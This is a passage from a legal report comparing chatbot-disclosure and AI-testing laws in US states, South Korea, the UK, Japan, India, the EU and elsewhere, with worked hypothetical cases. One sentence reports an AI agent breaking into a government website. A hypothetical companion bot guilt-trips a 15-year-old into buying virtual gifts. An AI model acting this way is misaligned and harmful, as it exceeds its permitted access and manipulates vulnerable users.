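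Maine and Utah have broader laws that are not aimed at companions (National Law Review, *Washington State Passes AI Companion Chatbot Law*, 2026). SB 243 exempts bots that only do customer service, such as Emma, the shop chatbot that poses as a human employee, and California's 2018 bot law may not cover her either. Maine's 2025 law does cover her, because it requires a notice whenever a business's chatbot could mislead a reasonable consumer into thinking it is human. In Utah, the shop normally has to reveal that Emma is an AI only if a customer clearly asks. Utah has stricter rules for mental-health chatbots and for some uses by licensed professionals, such as doctors.

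| State law | When users get a notice | How often it is repeated | Who can take the company to court |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 243 | If a reasonable person would think it human; always for known minors | Every three hours for known minors | Injured users |
| New York, companion law | At the start | Every three hours | Attorney general |
| Washington, HB 2225 | At the start | Every three hours; hourly for minors | Injured users and attorney general |
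| Oregon, SB 1546 | If a reasonable person would think it human; always for known or likely minors | Every three hours for minors | Injured users |
| Utah, general AI law | When a customer clearly asks | On each request | State authorities |
| Maine, chatbot law | If a reasonable consumer could think it human | No fixed interval | Attorney general, and perhaps customers who lose money |

Laws on consumer chatbots have spread quickly in both Democratic and Republican states. *Chatbot laws* (Eichen and Leong, 2026) counted 11 states with such laws by June 2026: California, Colorado, Connecticut, Georgia, Idaho, Iowa, Nebraska, New York, Oregon, Rhode Island and Washington. MultiState's *Trends in State AI Companion Chatbot Laws* (2026) reported that Hawaii's legislature had sent a bill to the governor and that Arizona's governor had vetoed one. Washington's and Oregon's laws take effect on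 1 January 2027.

### Children, self-harm and the right to sue

California, Oregon and Washington forbid companies from offering a companion chatbot without a protocol for users who express suicidal thoughts. The protocol must refer these users to a crisis service, and companies must publish details of the protocol. No state authority has to approve it, but these laws are stricter than the frontier laws in one respect, because a company without a protocol can't lawfully operate the product. An earlier version of California's SB 243 would also have required regular independent audits, but the final law doesn't.

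The three states differ more in their rules on children. California requires reasonable measures to prevent chatbots from producing sexually explicit images for minors or telling them to engage in sexual conduct. Oregon also bans simulated romance and emotional dependence. Washington forbids the most techniques, including excessive praise meant to prolong use, discouraging breaks, and encouraging children to keep secrets from their parents. Gluck notes that rules on what a chatbot may say to a child, such as Oregon's, may raise free speech problems under the First Amendment.

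These rules protect children only if the company has to treat them as children. California's duties apply when the operator knows that a user is a minor, which gives companies a reason not to ask. Oregon's apply when the operator has reason to believe that a user is a minor, for example because the user keeps mentioning ninth-grade homework. Washington's apply if the company knows that a user is a minor or directs the chatbot at minors, but the law doesn't define "directed".

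Users can sue under the companion chatbot laws of California, Oregon and Washington. In California and Oregon, a successful claimant receives actual damages or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater. Washington treats a violation as a breach of its consumer protection law. A court there can award actual damages and increase them up to threefold, with a cap of $25,000, according to Mondaq's *Washington's New AI Companion Chatbot Law*. New York leaves enforcement of its companion chatbot law to the attorney general.

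### One evening with a companion app

Suppose Alder launches Alder Friend, a companion app with a cartoon robot as its face, in March 2027, when both California's and Washington's laws apply. Daniel, an adult, talks to it from 7 p.m. to 10.30 p.m. If he is in Los Angeles, Alder doesn't have to tell him that it is AI, because no reasonable person would mistake the robot for a human. If he is in Seattle, Alder must tell him at 7 p.m. and again by 10 p.m., even if it is obvious.

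Leila is 15 and has entered her age. If she chats during the same hours in Los Angeles, Alder must disclose that she is talking to AI and, by 10 p.m., remind her of this and suggest a break. In Seattle, Alder must tell her at 7 p.m. and at least hourly after that, but the law doesn't require it to suggest a break.

At 10.30 p.m. Leila says she is going to bed. The robot answers that it will be lonely without her and asks her to buy it a $5 virtual gift so that they can stay friends. Washington requires Alder to take reasonable measures to prevent both the appeal to guilt and the request for a gift. California's SB 243 has no rule against either. If Leila asks whether a real person is typing, Washington also requires reasonable measures to stop the robot from saying yes. California has no express rule on this, but a false answer might mislead a reasonable person and so trigger the duty to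 give notice.

Suppose Leila bought 40 gifts for a total of $200, and Alder left out the required reminders on 20 evenings. In California, she would first have to show that the missing reminders injured her. If she did, and the court treated each evening as one violation, she could recover 20 × $1,000 = $20,000. In Washington, her claim would be for the $200 she lost, which a court could raise to $600. Washington's consumer law compensates injury to business or property, so she would probably recover nothing for distress alone. Alder may therefore have less reason to fear Leila's lawsuit in Washington, even though the rules there are stricter, but the state's attorney general can also sue.

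A company with users in every state may find it simplest to apply the strictest timetable everywhere. Gluck expects some operators to show hourly notices to all users so that they don't have to decide who is a minor.

### Federal bills on chatbot disclosure

No federal statute requires chatbots in general to identify themselves as AI. The Federal Trade Commission could act against a company whose chatbot deceives customers by claiming to be human, but the general ban on deceptive practices doesn't require a notice at the start of a conversation or at fixed intervals.

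IAPP's *A view from DC* mentions chatbot restrictions among the proposals in Congress. One of the most far-reaching is the GUARD Act, which Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in October 2025. It would require every AI chatbot to disclose that it is an AI at the start of each conversation and every 30 minutes thereafter, so Daniel would see at least seven notices in his evening with Alder Friend. As introduced, it would also require companies to verify users' ages and would ban companion chatbots for minors. It remains a bill, so Daniel's and Leila's protection still depends on where they live. A federal law that displaced state rules without replacing them would remove any protection those rules give them.

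## South Korea, the United Kingdom, Japan and others, 2024 to 2026

South Korea's AI Basic Act, which took effect on 22 January 2026, regulates both chatbot notices and the safety of the most capable models. Developers of the largest models must assess the models' risks and report to a minister, but they don't need permission to launch, and the maximum fine is only about $20,000. The United Kingdom tests models before release by agreement with developers, and Japan relies on cooperation and guidance. India told platforms in March 2024 to get permission before offering some AI models, but dropped the demand two weeks later.

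### What Korean companies must tell users

The Korean duties apply to AI developers and to businesses that build products or services on a developer's AI. Alder is a developer, and the travel agency with its branded booking assistant is an "AI-using business". The bank whose staff draft letters with Alder Chat is a deployer under the EU Act, but in Korea it is probably a user, and the Korean Act places no duties on users.

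South Korea's AI Basic Act requires companies to tell users in advance if a product runs on generative or "high-impact" AI, according to the law firm Shin & Kim's summary, *AI Basic Act Update* (2026). High-impact AI means systems that could significantly affect life, safety or fundamental rights in listed areas. The listed areas include medical devices, drinking water, school assessment, hiring and loans, according to CSET's translation of the Act, *Framework Act on the Development of Artificial Intelligence and Establishment of Trust* (2025).

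A company can put the notice on the screen, in the contract, in the user manual or in the terms of service. So a Korean shop could apparently keep presenting Emma as a human employee if its terms of service said its assistant used generative AI. The duty also depends on the technology rather than on whether a user might be misled. If Emma only chose from replies written by the shop's staff, it would probably not count as generative AI, and the shop would not have to give notice under this rule.

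Companies must also label what generative AI produces. For an ordinary picture, Alder can use either a label that people can see or a machine-readable mark such as a watermark. A deepfake needs a label that users can clearly recognise. A company needs neither the notice nor the label where the use of AI is already obvious, or where it uses the AI only for internal business.

The exception for internal use could leave out people the Act seems designed to protect. Kim Dong-won (2026), in *어디까지 고영향 AI인가…AI기본법 적용 현장서 혼선*, reports an example from the lawyer Kang Ji-won. A bank that builds its own AI to assess loan applications could argue that it provides loans rather than AI, so it is neither a developer nor an AI-using business and doesn't have to tell applicants about the software. Applicants who don't know that AI scored their application can hardly challenge the score. Kang said that the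 wording leaves room for this argument and that legislators should close the gap, but did not say the argument was correct.

### Safety duties above 10^26 operations

Article 32 contains the safety duties for the most capable AI. As Kim's *프런티어 AI, 규제 틀 안으로…안전관리 의무화 확산* (2026) explains, they apply only if the AI meets all three conditions in the government's enforcement decree:

- its training used at least 10^26 operations in total;
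- it uses the most advanced AI technology;
- it could have a widespread and serious effect on life, physical safety or fundamental rights.

Alder-1, at 1.2 × 10^26 operations, meets the first condition. That alone would make it a frontier model in California, but in Korea Alder could still argue that the model fails one of the other conditions. The second condition will probably get easier to contest as the model ages.

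If Article 32 applies, Alder must identify, assess and reduce the model's risks throughout its life. It must also set up a system to monitor and respond to safety incidents, and submit the results to the Minister of Science and ICT. The Korean Act doesn't prescribe particular tests or a pass mark.

These duties made South Korea the first country with safety duties for such models in force, although the EU and California already had their own. Korean officials called the duties a world first, as Jie (2026) reported in *South Korea sets AI safety rules, first in world*.

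Article 32 implies assessment before release, because a model's whole life includes its development. But Alder doesn't have to wait for the minister to accept its results. The timing is clearer for high-impact AI. Before offering a product, a company must check whether the product falls into that class, and can ask the minister to decide. If it does, the company needs a risk management plan, a plan for explaining the AI's results, measures to protect users, and human supervision. It must publish the main points and keep records for five years.

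None of this requires outside certification, which remains voluntary. The Korea Legislation Research Institute (2026) translates the heading of Article 30 as "Support for verification and certification of AI safety and trustworthiness". Assessing a high-impact system's effect on fundamental rights is also voluntary, although public bodies must give priority to products that have been assessed. The International Trade Administration's *South Korea AI Basic Act*, a US government guide, still advises American companies to check their compliance before launch.

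The Act also provides for a national AI Safety Institute, which had opened in November 2024. *'깜깜이' 평가 벗는다…AI안전연구소, 모델 성적표 공개 기조로* (Lee Na-yeon, 2026) reports that the institute tests leading Korean and foreign models, and that it kept the results private until June 2026, when it decided to publish them gradually. Its tests give the public some evidence that doesn't come from the developers, but Article 32 doesn't make a model's release conditional on them.

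### The dispute over the details

In August 2026 the science ministry was consulting on a draft notice that would turn Article 32 into detailed instructions. The Business Software Alliance (BSA), a trade group whose members include Microsoft and OpenAI, asked the ministry to wait. The ministry had set up a working group in March to review the whole Act, so companies might have to prepare for rules that it would soon revise. Much of the dispute is about who has to comply and which incidents count.

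Under the draft, fine-tuning counts towards the compute total, and a company that brings a model within Article 32 by a "substantial modification" takes on all the duties. Suppose Cedar trains a model with 9.6 × 10^25 operations, just below the threshold, and the travel agency fine-tunes it with another 5 × 10^24, taking the total over the threshold to 1.01 × 10^26. If the modification counts as substantial and the other two conditions are met, the agency has to assess the risks of the entire model. Under the European Commission's guidelines, the agency would become the provider of the modified model only if its fine-tuning used more than a third of Cedar's compute, or 3.2 × 10^25 operations.

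BSA's *Recommendations on Draft Notice to Implement Article 32 of AI Basic Act* (2026) objects that such a company can't see the original training data or test results. It recommends making the company responsible only for risks from its own changes. That would be fairer to the agency, but Cedar's original model is below the threshold, so under Article 32 nobody would have to assess the risks from the first 9.6 × 10^25 operations.

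The draft also sets three deadlines for reporting safety incidents. A company must report an incident within 24 hours of becoming aware of it, describe its initial response within seven days of that report, and explain the cause, the harm and its plan to prevent a repeat within 15 days. BSA considers the 24-hour deadline out of step with the EU and California, but in the most urgent cases California also allows only 24 hours and the EU's Code of Practice only two days.

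BSA wants the reporting period to start only when a company has confirmed the incident, which would give companies a reason to investigate slowly. Its objection to the draft's definition of an incident is stronger. The definition includes infringements of fundamental rights, which in the Korean constitution include privacy, property and freedom of occupation, so a company can't easily tell a reportable incident from an ordinary chatbot mistake. BSA warns that companies might respond by listing fewer risks in their assessments, since a listed risk could later become an incident they have to report.

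In November 2026, South Korea's national AI strategy committee decided to revise the AI Basic Act and other existing laws before writing new ones, according to *AI 입법, 기존 법률 개정 우선…국가AI전략위 3차 전체회의서 확정* (Kim, 2026).

### Small fines and a grace period

The maximum fine is 30 million won. A company can be fined directly for failing to give users advance notice, but if it leaves out a label, the ministry first orders it to correct the problem. The ministry can also order a company to suspend an unlawful activity, but Venture Square's *The Basic AI Act* puts the fine for ignoring such an order at the same 30 million won.

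The Korean fine is about a fiftieth of the $1 million that California can seek for one violation of SB 53, and about 0.004 per cent of annual revenue for a company that takes in $500 million. A large developer therefore has more to fear from the publicity, or from losing Korean government customers, than from the fine.

Foreign companies above a certain size must appoint a representative in Korea, who submits their Article 32 results. One threshold is an average of more than a million daily users of the company's AI in Korea over three months. A company without a representative can be fined up to 30 million won.

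For now, the ministry is barely using these powers. In December 2025 it rejected calls to suspend the duties but promised a grace period on fines (Yoo, 2025, *South Korea sticks with draft AI-law decree, pledges flexible management*). The grace period was to last at least a year. Meanwhile, the ministry investigates only in exceptional cases, such as deaths or human rights violations. The duties have therefore been binding since January 2026, but a company that ignores them has run little risk of a penalty.

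The grace period is due to end in January 2027. On 8 December 2026 the Korea Enterprises Federation, an employers' group, asked the government to extend it because the detailed criteria were still unsettled. Kim Si-so (2026) reports in *경총 “AI 기본법 제재 유예 더 늘려야”…중소·스타트업도 “준비 안 됐다”* that small companies and start-ups also said they weren't ready. The federation has a good case on high-impact AI and Article 32, but a weaker one on the user notice, which takes one sentence on a screen and which companies have known about since the Act passed in January 2025.

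### How Britain tests models without a statute

The UK's AI Security Institute has no power to demand access to a model. It is part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, which set it up in November 2023 as the AI Safety Institute and renamed it in February 2025. Developers let its staff use unreleased models under voluntary agreements. The UK's memorandum with OpenAI, signed in July 2025, is explicitly not legally binding.

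If Alder agreed to a test, it would give the institute's researchers accounts to send Alder-1 questions and tasks. They might also get a version with fewer safeguards. Alder would decide which version they see and for how long. The researchers would then give Alder their findings, ideally early enough for it to fix problems before the launch.

In 2024 the institute and its American counterpart tested an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet before release. They examined its biological, cyber and software development abilities, and its safeguards. They published their report on 19 November, four weeks after Anthropic released the model on 22 October. Their report on OpenAI's o1, which they also tested before release, came out 13 days after the model did.

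No statute requires the institute to publish its results or gives it a right to publish what it learned in confidence. It has said it will withhold details that could help people misuse a model or that are commercially sensitive. A short public report therefore doesn't necessarily mean the testers found little.

The institute can't delay a launch either. If its researchers asked Alder for six weeks and got three, they could complain to ministers, but Alder could still launch Alder Chat on the planned day. Companies still have reasons to cooperate, because they get free testing from specialists who can draw on the government's knowledge of national security, and because refusing would strengthen the case for legislation. Even so, by April 2024 the institute had not received most of the access promised at Bletchley Park.

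The Labour Party promised in its 2024 election manifesto to place binding rules on the few companies that develop the most powerful models. The King's Speech that July, which sets out the government's legislative plans, repeated the aim but did not name a bill. In November 2024 the technology secretary, Peter Kyle, said the government would make the voluntary testing agreements legally binding. Ministers then repeatedly postponed the bill and had not published it by the end of 2025.

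Britain also had no general law at that point requiring chatbots to identify themselves. Its consumer law bans misleading commercial practices, so a shop that let Emma pass as human might break that law if the deception affected customers' decisions. The Competition and Markets Authority can fine a company up to 10 per cent of its worldwide turnover, far more than Korea can for a missing AI notice. To do so, the authority would have to show that Emma misled people.

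### Japan's duty to cooperate

Japan has a statute on AI but enforces it mainly through persuasion. Parliament passed the AI Promotion Act in May 2025, and it took full effect on 1 September. The Act set up a headquarters for AI policy under the prime minister and required the government to write a national plan and guidelines.

Companies that develop or use AI in their business must cooperate with government measures, but the Act sets no penalty for refusing. If AI infringes people's rights, the government can investigate and then offer guidance or advice. For example, if Alder Chat repeatedly gave Japanese users dangerous medical advice, officials could ask Alder for information and urge it to change the product, but they couldn't fine Alder or make it withdraw the chatbot under this Act. Other laws, such as those on medicine or personal data, would still apply.

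The Japanese government chose this approach because it wanted more investment in AI and thought existing laws covered many of the harms. Guidance is also easier to update than a statute. But guidance works best on companies that care about their relations with the government, and a foreign developer without an office or large customers in Japan may not care.

Japan's AI Promotion Act requires neither a chatbot notice nor a test before release. Simmons & Simmons' *AI View* (2026) reported in September 2026 that Japan had adopted a code of principles for developers and providers of generative AI. A draft of the code from December 2025 covered transparency and intellectual property, and asked companies to follow each principle or explain why they didn't.

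### India's two weeks of approval before release

On 1 March 2024, India's IT ministry issued an advisory telling online platforms to get the government's explicit permission before offering "under-tested" or unreliable AI models to Indian users. Platforms also had to label such models as possibly unreliable and report within 15 days on what they had done to comply. The ministry did not define an unreliable model, set a test or say how long a decision would take. Since every large language model makes mistakes, Alder could not have known whether it needed permission.

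The advisory followed a public row over an answer from Google's Gemini chatbot about Prime Minister Narendra Modi. Start-ups protested, and a minister soon said the requirement was meant for large platforms, not for them. Lawyers also doubted that a ministry could create a licensing system without new legislation. On 15 March, the ministry replaced the advisory with one that dropped the permission requirement but kept the labels.

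The episode is weak evidence about whether approval before release can work, because India demanded permission without building a system for granting it. China's system, by contrast, has published criteria, test accounts and officials who review the filings.

India has since concentrated on labelling. In October 2025 the ministry proposed that labels cover at least a tenth of an AI-made image. The final rules, in force since 20 February 2026, dropped that minimum size. They require clear labels on realistic synthetic images, sound and video, and embedded data that identifies the content as synthetic. Large social media platforms must ask users whether their uploads are AI-generated and check the answers. A platform that knowingly ignores the rules can lose its protection from liability for what users post. The rules don't require chatbots to tell users that they are chatbots.

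### Vietnam, Brazil, Canada and Australia

Vietnam's AI Law, passed in December 2025, took effect on 1 March 2026. Providers must design systems that interact directly with people so that users can recognise them as AI, and must put machine-readable marks on generated images, sound and video. They must also classify each system by risk before putting it into use, and notify the science ministry if the risk is medium or high. High-risk systems need a conformity assessment before use, which the provider can usually carry out itself. Systems on a government list, however, need a certificate from an outside body. Most systems already in use have until March 2027 to comply.

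Brazil's Senate approved a general AI bill, No. 2338 of 2023, in December 2024, but the Chamber of Deputies had not voted on it by the end of 2025. The Senate's text would give people a right to know that they are interacting with AI. It would also require extra risk assessments for high-risk systems, with fines of up to 50 million reais (about $9 million) or 2 per cent of revenue.

Canada's proposed Artificial Intelligence and Data Act lapsed in January 2025, when the prime minister ended the parliamentary session. The government had not introduced a replacement by the end of 2025 and relied on a voluntary code for generative AI.

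Australia announced in November 2026 that it would legislate to require independent assessments and incident reports from frontier AI developers and to create a dedicated regulator. OpenAI had told the government in September that an AI agent had broken into a government website, and the government judged that OpenAI had not disclosed enough. The plan is not yet a bill, so its thresholds and dates are undecided.

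The table shows the latest position described above, and the UK, Brazil and Canada may have changed their rules during 2026.

| Country | Chatbot notice | Testing rule | Sanction | In force |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| South Korea | Yes, for generative and high-impact AI | Duty to assess and report above 10^26 operations, with two further conditions | Up to 30 million won; few penalties during the grace period | 22 January 2026 |
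| United Kingdom | No general duty | Voluntary government testing | None for refusing a test | No AI statute by the end of 2025 |
| Japan | Not in the AI Promotion Act | None; duty to cooperate with government measures | None in the Act | 1 September 2025 |
| India | No; labels on synthetic content | None; approval demand withdrawn in 2024 | Platforms can lose protection from liability | 20 February 2026, for labels |
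| Vietnam | Yes | Conformity assessment for high-risk systems, some by an outside body | Administrative penalties | 1 March 2026 |
| Brazil | Proposed | Risk assessment proposed | Up to 50 million reais or 2% of revenue proposed | Bill pending at the end of 2025 |
| Canada | No general duty | Voluntary code | None in the code | No AI statute by the end of 2025 |
| Australia | Not part of the November plan | Independent assessment planned | Not yet set | Plan announced in November 2026 |

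## EU chatbot disclosure, from August 2026

Since 2 August 2026, Article 50(1) of the AI Act has required providers to design AI systems that interact directly with people, such as a shop's chatbot, so that those people learn they are dealing with AI. Article 50(5) requires the notice to be clear, distinguishable and accessible, and to come no later than the first interaction. Eduverse's *Transparency obligations for certain AI systems* reproduces both provisions as amended in July 2026.

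The Digital Omnibus gave existing systems until 2 December 2026 to start marking the content they generate, but it gave existing chatbots no extra time to add a disclosure notice. Open-source chatbots need the notice too, because the Act's general exemption for open-source systems doesn't extend to Article 50.

The European Commission explains in detail how it reads the Article in guidelines annexed to its *Approval of the content of the draft Communication from the Commission* (2026). The approval is dated 20 July, so companies had less than two weeks with the final wording before the Article applied, although they had already seen a consultation draft. The text is available in English and 22 other EU languages on the Commission's web page *Guidelines on transparency obligations for providers and deployers of AI systems* (2026), last updated on 5 November. The guidelines go further than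 the wording of the Act on two points.

### Which systems need a notice

The European Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act*, a set of answers to common questions, lists four conditions. A system needs a notice only if it meets all of them:

1. It is an AI system. An out-of-office email or a fixed rule-based reply is not.
2. Its provider intends it to have a genuine two-way exchange with people. A face-recognition gate only collects data, so it fails this condition.
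3. It communicates with the person directly, not through a human.
4. The other party is a person rather than another machine. Professionals count as well as consumers.

The exchange can be text, speech or a robot's movements, and the AI can start it. A single question and answer can be enough. The table applies the conditions to some of the European Commission's examples.

| System | Notice needed? | Main reason |
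|---|---|---|
| Customer-support chatbot | Yes | It answers the customer itself |
| AI companion or robot pet | Yes | People talk to it or play with it |
| AI bot on a social network | Yes | Other users can reply to it |
| AI tool that helps support staff write to customers | No | A human deals with the customer |
| Spam filter | No | It collects feedback but holds no exchange |
| Robot on a closed assembly line | No | It has no contact with people |

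Some boundaries are hard to draw. The guidelines exclude "single-turn route-planning tools" but accept that a single prompt and reply can be an interaction. Route planners are presumably excluded because they return a result without appearing to converse. Alder could still have trouble classifying a travel tool that answers one typed question in friendly sentences.

A company can't avoid the disclosure duty by putting an employee between the chatbot and the customer in name only. If a shop's chatbot, Emma, writes 300 replies an hour and an employee clicks "send" on each without reading it, the shop still has to disclose Emma, because the exception for human intermediaries applies only if people properly review the replies and are the customer's main contact. If Emma writes some replies and staff write others, the notice has to cover Emma's.

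### Why the duty falls on the provider

The provider is best placed to build a notice into the chatbot. Hundreds of businesses may use the same chatbot, and many of the people who talk to it will have no contract with its provider. The European Commission therefore expects the provider to make sure that everyone who interacts with the chatbot is told that it is an AI, for as long as it is in use and whichever business is using it.

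A provider outside the EU has the same duty if it offers its system in the EU or if people use the system's output there in a way the provider could foresee.

A company that adapts somebody else's chatbot can also become a provider. In the guidelines' example, a company modifies a generative system, for instance with new training data, and puts it into service under its own name. The company is then the provider of the new system, and the original provider remains responsible for the old one. The guidelines do not set a minimum for how much the system must be modified. The one-third compute threshold applies to duties for models, not to the chatbot notice.

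It is less clear whether a company that changes only the chatbot's name is its provider. If the travel agency put its logo on an unmodified copy of Alder Chat, it would neither have developed the system nor, in the ordinary sense, have had it developed. Article 25 expressly makes a company the provider if it puts its name on someone else's high-risk system, but the Act has no such rule for ordinary chatbots. The agency and Alder would be wise to agree in their contract who supplies the notice.

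Article 50(1) places no duty on deployers. If a bank used Alder Chat on its website and covered the notice with its own banner, the bank would apparently not breach that paragraph unless the change made it a provider, though it might breach consumer law by misleading its customers. This gap is a weakness of putting the whole duty on the provider, who can't monitor every website that displays its notice.

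### What a valid notice looks like

Companies can choose how to tell users that they are dealing with AI. They can put the disclosure in the chatbot's first message, display a banner such as "You are interacting with an AI system", or have a voice assistant say it aloud. The European Commission recommends combining methods, for example a greeting with a label that stays on the screen, and placing the label near the text input box.

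It considers several common practices insufficient on their own:

- a sentence in the terms and conditions, a web address or the documentation;
- a watermark or other machine-readable mark that the user can't perceive;
- a vague name such as "assistant", or a human-like image that may mislead;
- a general statement such as "Services on this website use AI";
- a technical description such as "this system uses LLMs" (large language models).

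The first item differs from the law in South Korea, where a company can put its notice in the terms of service. The third affects many existing products, because companies have long called their chatbots assistants and given them human first names. The shop may keep the name Emma, but it needs to add that Emma is AI.

"Clear" means that people can notice and understand the notice, and "distinguishable" means that they can tell it apart from the rest of the screen. A notice in pale grey text under a large photograph of a smiling woman would probably fail both tests. Existing EU accessibility law may also require the notice to work for people with disabilities, for example with the screen-reading software that blind people use. A tone at the start of a call can support a spoken notice but can't replace it.

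Each new user needs to receive the notice. The guidelines are less consistent about returning users. According to one passage, a single prominent notice before a person's first interaction is likely to be enough in most cases. According to another, the provider should give the notice at least once at the start of an interactive session. A regular user of Alder Chat might therefore need only one notice in total, or several a day. Alder can avoid the problem by putting a permanent label beside the text box, where users will see it at the start of every session without being interrupted.

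Any provider whose chatbot is open to the general public has to take children into account, even if it doesn't aim the product at them. The notice's wording must suit their age and be easy to understand. An eight-year-old would probably not understand a label such as "Conversational agent powered by generative AI". Where children are part of the target audience, the European Commission also wants the notice to be in the country's official language and presented engagingly, for instance with a cartoon character or a short video.

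### When one notice is not enough

Providers will probably have to repeat the notice in riskier situations. The European Commission mentions companion chatbots that users may become attached to, users in emotional distress, advice on money, insurance, law or health, complaints handling, and conversations with vulnerable people. The Commission doesn't say how often to repeat the notice, whereas Washington State will require hourly reminders for minors from January 2027. Providers in the EU can therefore adapt reminders to the conversation, but they can't be certain that a regulator will agree with their choice.

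Suppose Leila, the 15-year-old who uses Alder Friend, lives in Paris. Alder has to tell her at the start, in words suitable for her age, that the robot is AI, and should remind her during a long evening. If she asks whether a real person is typing, the system has to say it is AI. It also has to tell her if she never asks but her messages suggest she is confused, for example if she offers to meet the robot after school.

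Children, older people and people with limited literacy all use general chatbots, so nearly every public chatbot interacts with some vulnerable people. If that alone made reminders necessary, the general rule that one notice is enough in "most instances" would apply to only a small minority of consumer products. A more workable reading is that a provider needs reminders when it designs a product for vulnerable people or has signs that a user is vulnerable.

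### The exception for obvious machines

Article 50(1) requires no notice if the use of AI is obvious to a reasonably observant person, a standard that comes from EU consumer law. The provider identifies the people likely to use its system, including those outside its target group, and then considers whether an average member of that audience would realise in the circumstances that they are dealing with AI. Most people know chatbots exist but may still fail to recognise one, so general awareness isn't enough to meet the standard.

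The European Commission would limit the exception to cases with "almost no doubt left". Its examples of exempt systems include a code-review chatbot available only to professional developers, a diagnostic tool for trained health professionals, and a computer-controlled character in a single-player video game. The exception doesn't cover a robot pet that closely resembles a real animal, or a helpdesk chatbot whose replies a customer might mistake for a person's.

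Alder Chat needs a notice even though Alder advertises it as AI and almost everyone who opens it knows what it is. The guidelines rule out the exception when a system is open to the public and its potential users include vulnerable people for whom it is less obvious that the system is AI. California law doesn't require a notice for Daniel, the adult who chats with a cartoon robot in Los Angeles, but EU law probably would if he were in Paris.

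This is one point where the guidelines may go further than the Act. Article 50(1) refers to a reasonably observant person, not the least observant member of the audience. Under the preamble, providers should consider age and disability when "implementing that obligation", but this arguably concerns how they give the notice, not whether they must give one. A company could argue this in court, but few are likely to because adding a label costs so little.

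Even when the exception applies, a trader may have to disclose the AI under consumer law. If Alder sells a subscription to a virtual coach, the fact that software does the coaching may be a main characteristic of the service. Alder would then have to tell customers this before they sign up, even if it might become obvious in the first session.

### The exception for law enforcement

The final Act kept the 2021 proposal's exception for systems that the law authorises for fighting crime. For example, an undercover AI agent that talks to suspected fraudsters would be useless if it had to disclose that it was an AI. Other public authorities can rely on the exception if the authorising law defines the purpose and contains safeguards for people's rights.

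Systems that the public uses to report crimes, such as a police chatbot that takes burglary reports or a bank's AI hotline for reporting fraud, still need a notice. If the police use the same system for undercover work and ordinary enquiries, the European Commission judges each use separately, so people making ordinary enquiries must still receive a notice.

### What agents have to disclose

AI agents carry out tasks such as making bookings, sending emails or negotiating purchases, and may contact people who have never chosen to use AI. The European Commission expects the agents to disclose that they are AI and who they are acting for.

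With the second disclosure, the guidelines again go beyond the wording of Article 50(1), which requires only that people learn they are interacting with an AI system. The Commission wants accountability, so that the person dealing with an agent knows who delegated the task and who answers for the consequences. That is sensible if, for example, an agent orders 40 restaurant meals and nobody comes. But human agents can often negotiate without naming their client, for example when a well-known buyer fears that a seller will raise the price. On the Commission's reading, an AI agent could not do this, so a client who wants to stay anonymous would have to hire a person.

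Providers often can't predict whom an agent will contact. In that case, they should build the disclosure into the agent's basic design and instruct it to identify itself whenever it is reasonably likely to reach a person. The agent must also remind its user that it is AI at important steps, such as when it asks for authorisation or reports a result, including when it has relied on information from another AI system. The guidelines suggest, but don't require, digital credentials to make an agent's identity verifiable, for example from the EU's planned identity wallets.

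### A shop's support chatbot

Suppose a shoe shop in Lyon buys access to Alder-1 and pays a software firm to build Emma, a support chatbot for the shop's website, on it. The shop is the provider because it has had the system developed and puts it into service under its own name. Alder supplies only the model, and Article 50(1) doesn't apply to models, so the shop can't answer a complaint by saying that Alder-1 came without a notice.

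Emma meets all four conditions. It is an AI system, it is built to answer questions, it replies to customers directly, and those customers are people. The exception for systems that are obviously AI doesn't cover Emma, because the Commission lists a helpdesk chatbot as an example of a system that needs a notice.

Emma currently appears with a photograph of a young woman and the greeting "Hi, I'm Emma, your assistant!" The shop mentions AI in paragraph 14 of its terms and conditions. Neither the greeting nor this mention is sufficient disclosure. The shop could change the greeting to "Hi, I'm Emma, an AI system. I can help with orders and returns" and add a permanent "AI" label next to the text box. It should probably also replace the photograph, which contradicts the notice.

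A customer called Paul then complains about a pair of boots. A human employee takes over for ten minutes and hands the conversation back to Emma. The shop should tell Paul about both changes, since he might otherwise believe he is still talking to the employee. The Commission also expects reminders during complaints handling. If the employee had read and corrected Emma's draft replies and sent them personally, Paul would not need a notice for those replies.

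If the shop instead subscribes to a support chatbot that Alder offers under its own name and that needs no modification, Alder is the provider and has to build in the notice. A different authority then supervises the system.

### An agent that telephones a restaurant

In 2018 Google demonstrated Duplex, a system that phoned businesses to make bookings in a convincingly human voice. After critics objected that the people who answered did not know they were talking to a machine, Google promised to build in a disclosure. Article 50(1) now requires disclosure in such calls in the EU.

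Suppose Daniel, now in Paris, asks an Alder agent to book a restaurant table. The agent phones the restaurant, and a waiter called Karim answers. Alder owes Karim the disclosure because he is a natural person, even though he is working for a business. He has never seen Alder's website or accepted its terms, so the agent has to tell him on the call that it is an AI, before discussing the booking: "Hello, this is an AI agent calling for Daniel Martin. I'd like to book a table for this evening."

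It is no defence that Alder couldn't have known this agent would speak to Karim, because calls to people are an entirely foreseeable use of an agent that books restaurants. Alder also couldn't rely on a robotic voice, unless it left an ordinary listener on a noisy telephone line in almost no doubt that it was an AI.

If the restaurant has its own AI answering service, two machines may arrange the booking with no person on the line. Exchanges between machines don't need a notice, but Alder's agent should identify itself anyway, because it can't reliably tell whether a person has answered, and a waiter might pick up halfway through. The answering service also has to identify itself to callers, most of whom will be people. When Alder's agent reports the booking to Daniel, it should say that another AI system confirmed it, since he may want to check the booking before inviting three friends.

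### Who enforces the rule

National market surveillance authorities, which also check product safety, supervise most chatbots. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), better known as the Digital Omnibus, makes the AI Office responsible for two kinds of system. The first is systems whose provider, or another company in the same group, also developed the underlying model, with exceptions for some regulated products and sensitive public uses. The second is systems that form part of a very large online platform or search engine designated under the EU's Digital Services Act. The European Data Protection Supervisor covers the EU's own institutions.

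The AI Office supervises Alder Chat because Alder made both the chatbot and its model. A French authority supervises the shoe shop's chatbot, Emma, although it runs on the same model. If a flaw in Alder-1 caused Emma to give wrong answers about whether it is an AI, the French authority would have to start with the shop.

Anyone with grounds to suspect a breach can complain, including a person who has never bought anything from the company. If the French authority receives a complaint about Alder Chat, it can ask the AI Office to look into it. The AI Office then has up to four months to say whether it will act. It can demand information, inspect offices in the EU and order a company to give it access to the system. A company under investigation can offer commitments, which the AI Office can make binding. Unlike California's companion chatbot law, the AI Act doesn't give users a fixed sum in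 compensation, so Leila would have to rely on the authorities or on other laws.

### How high a fine can be

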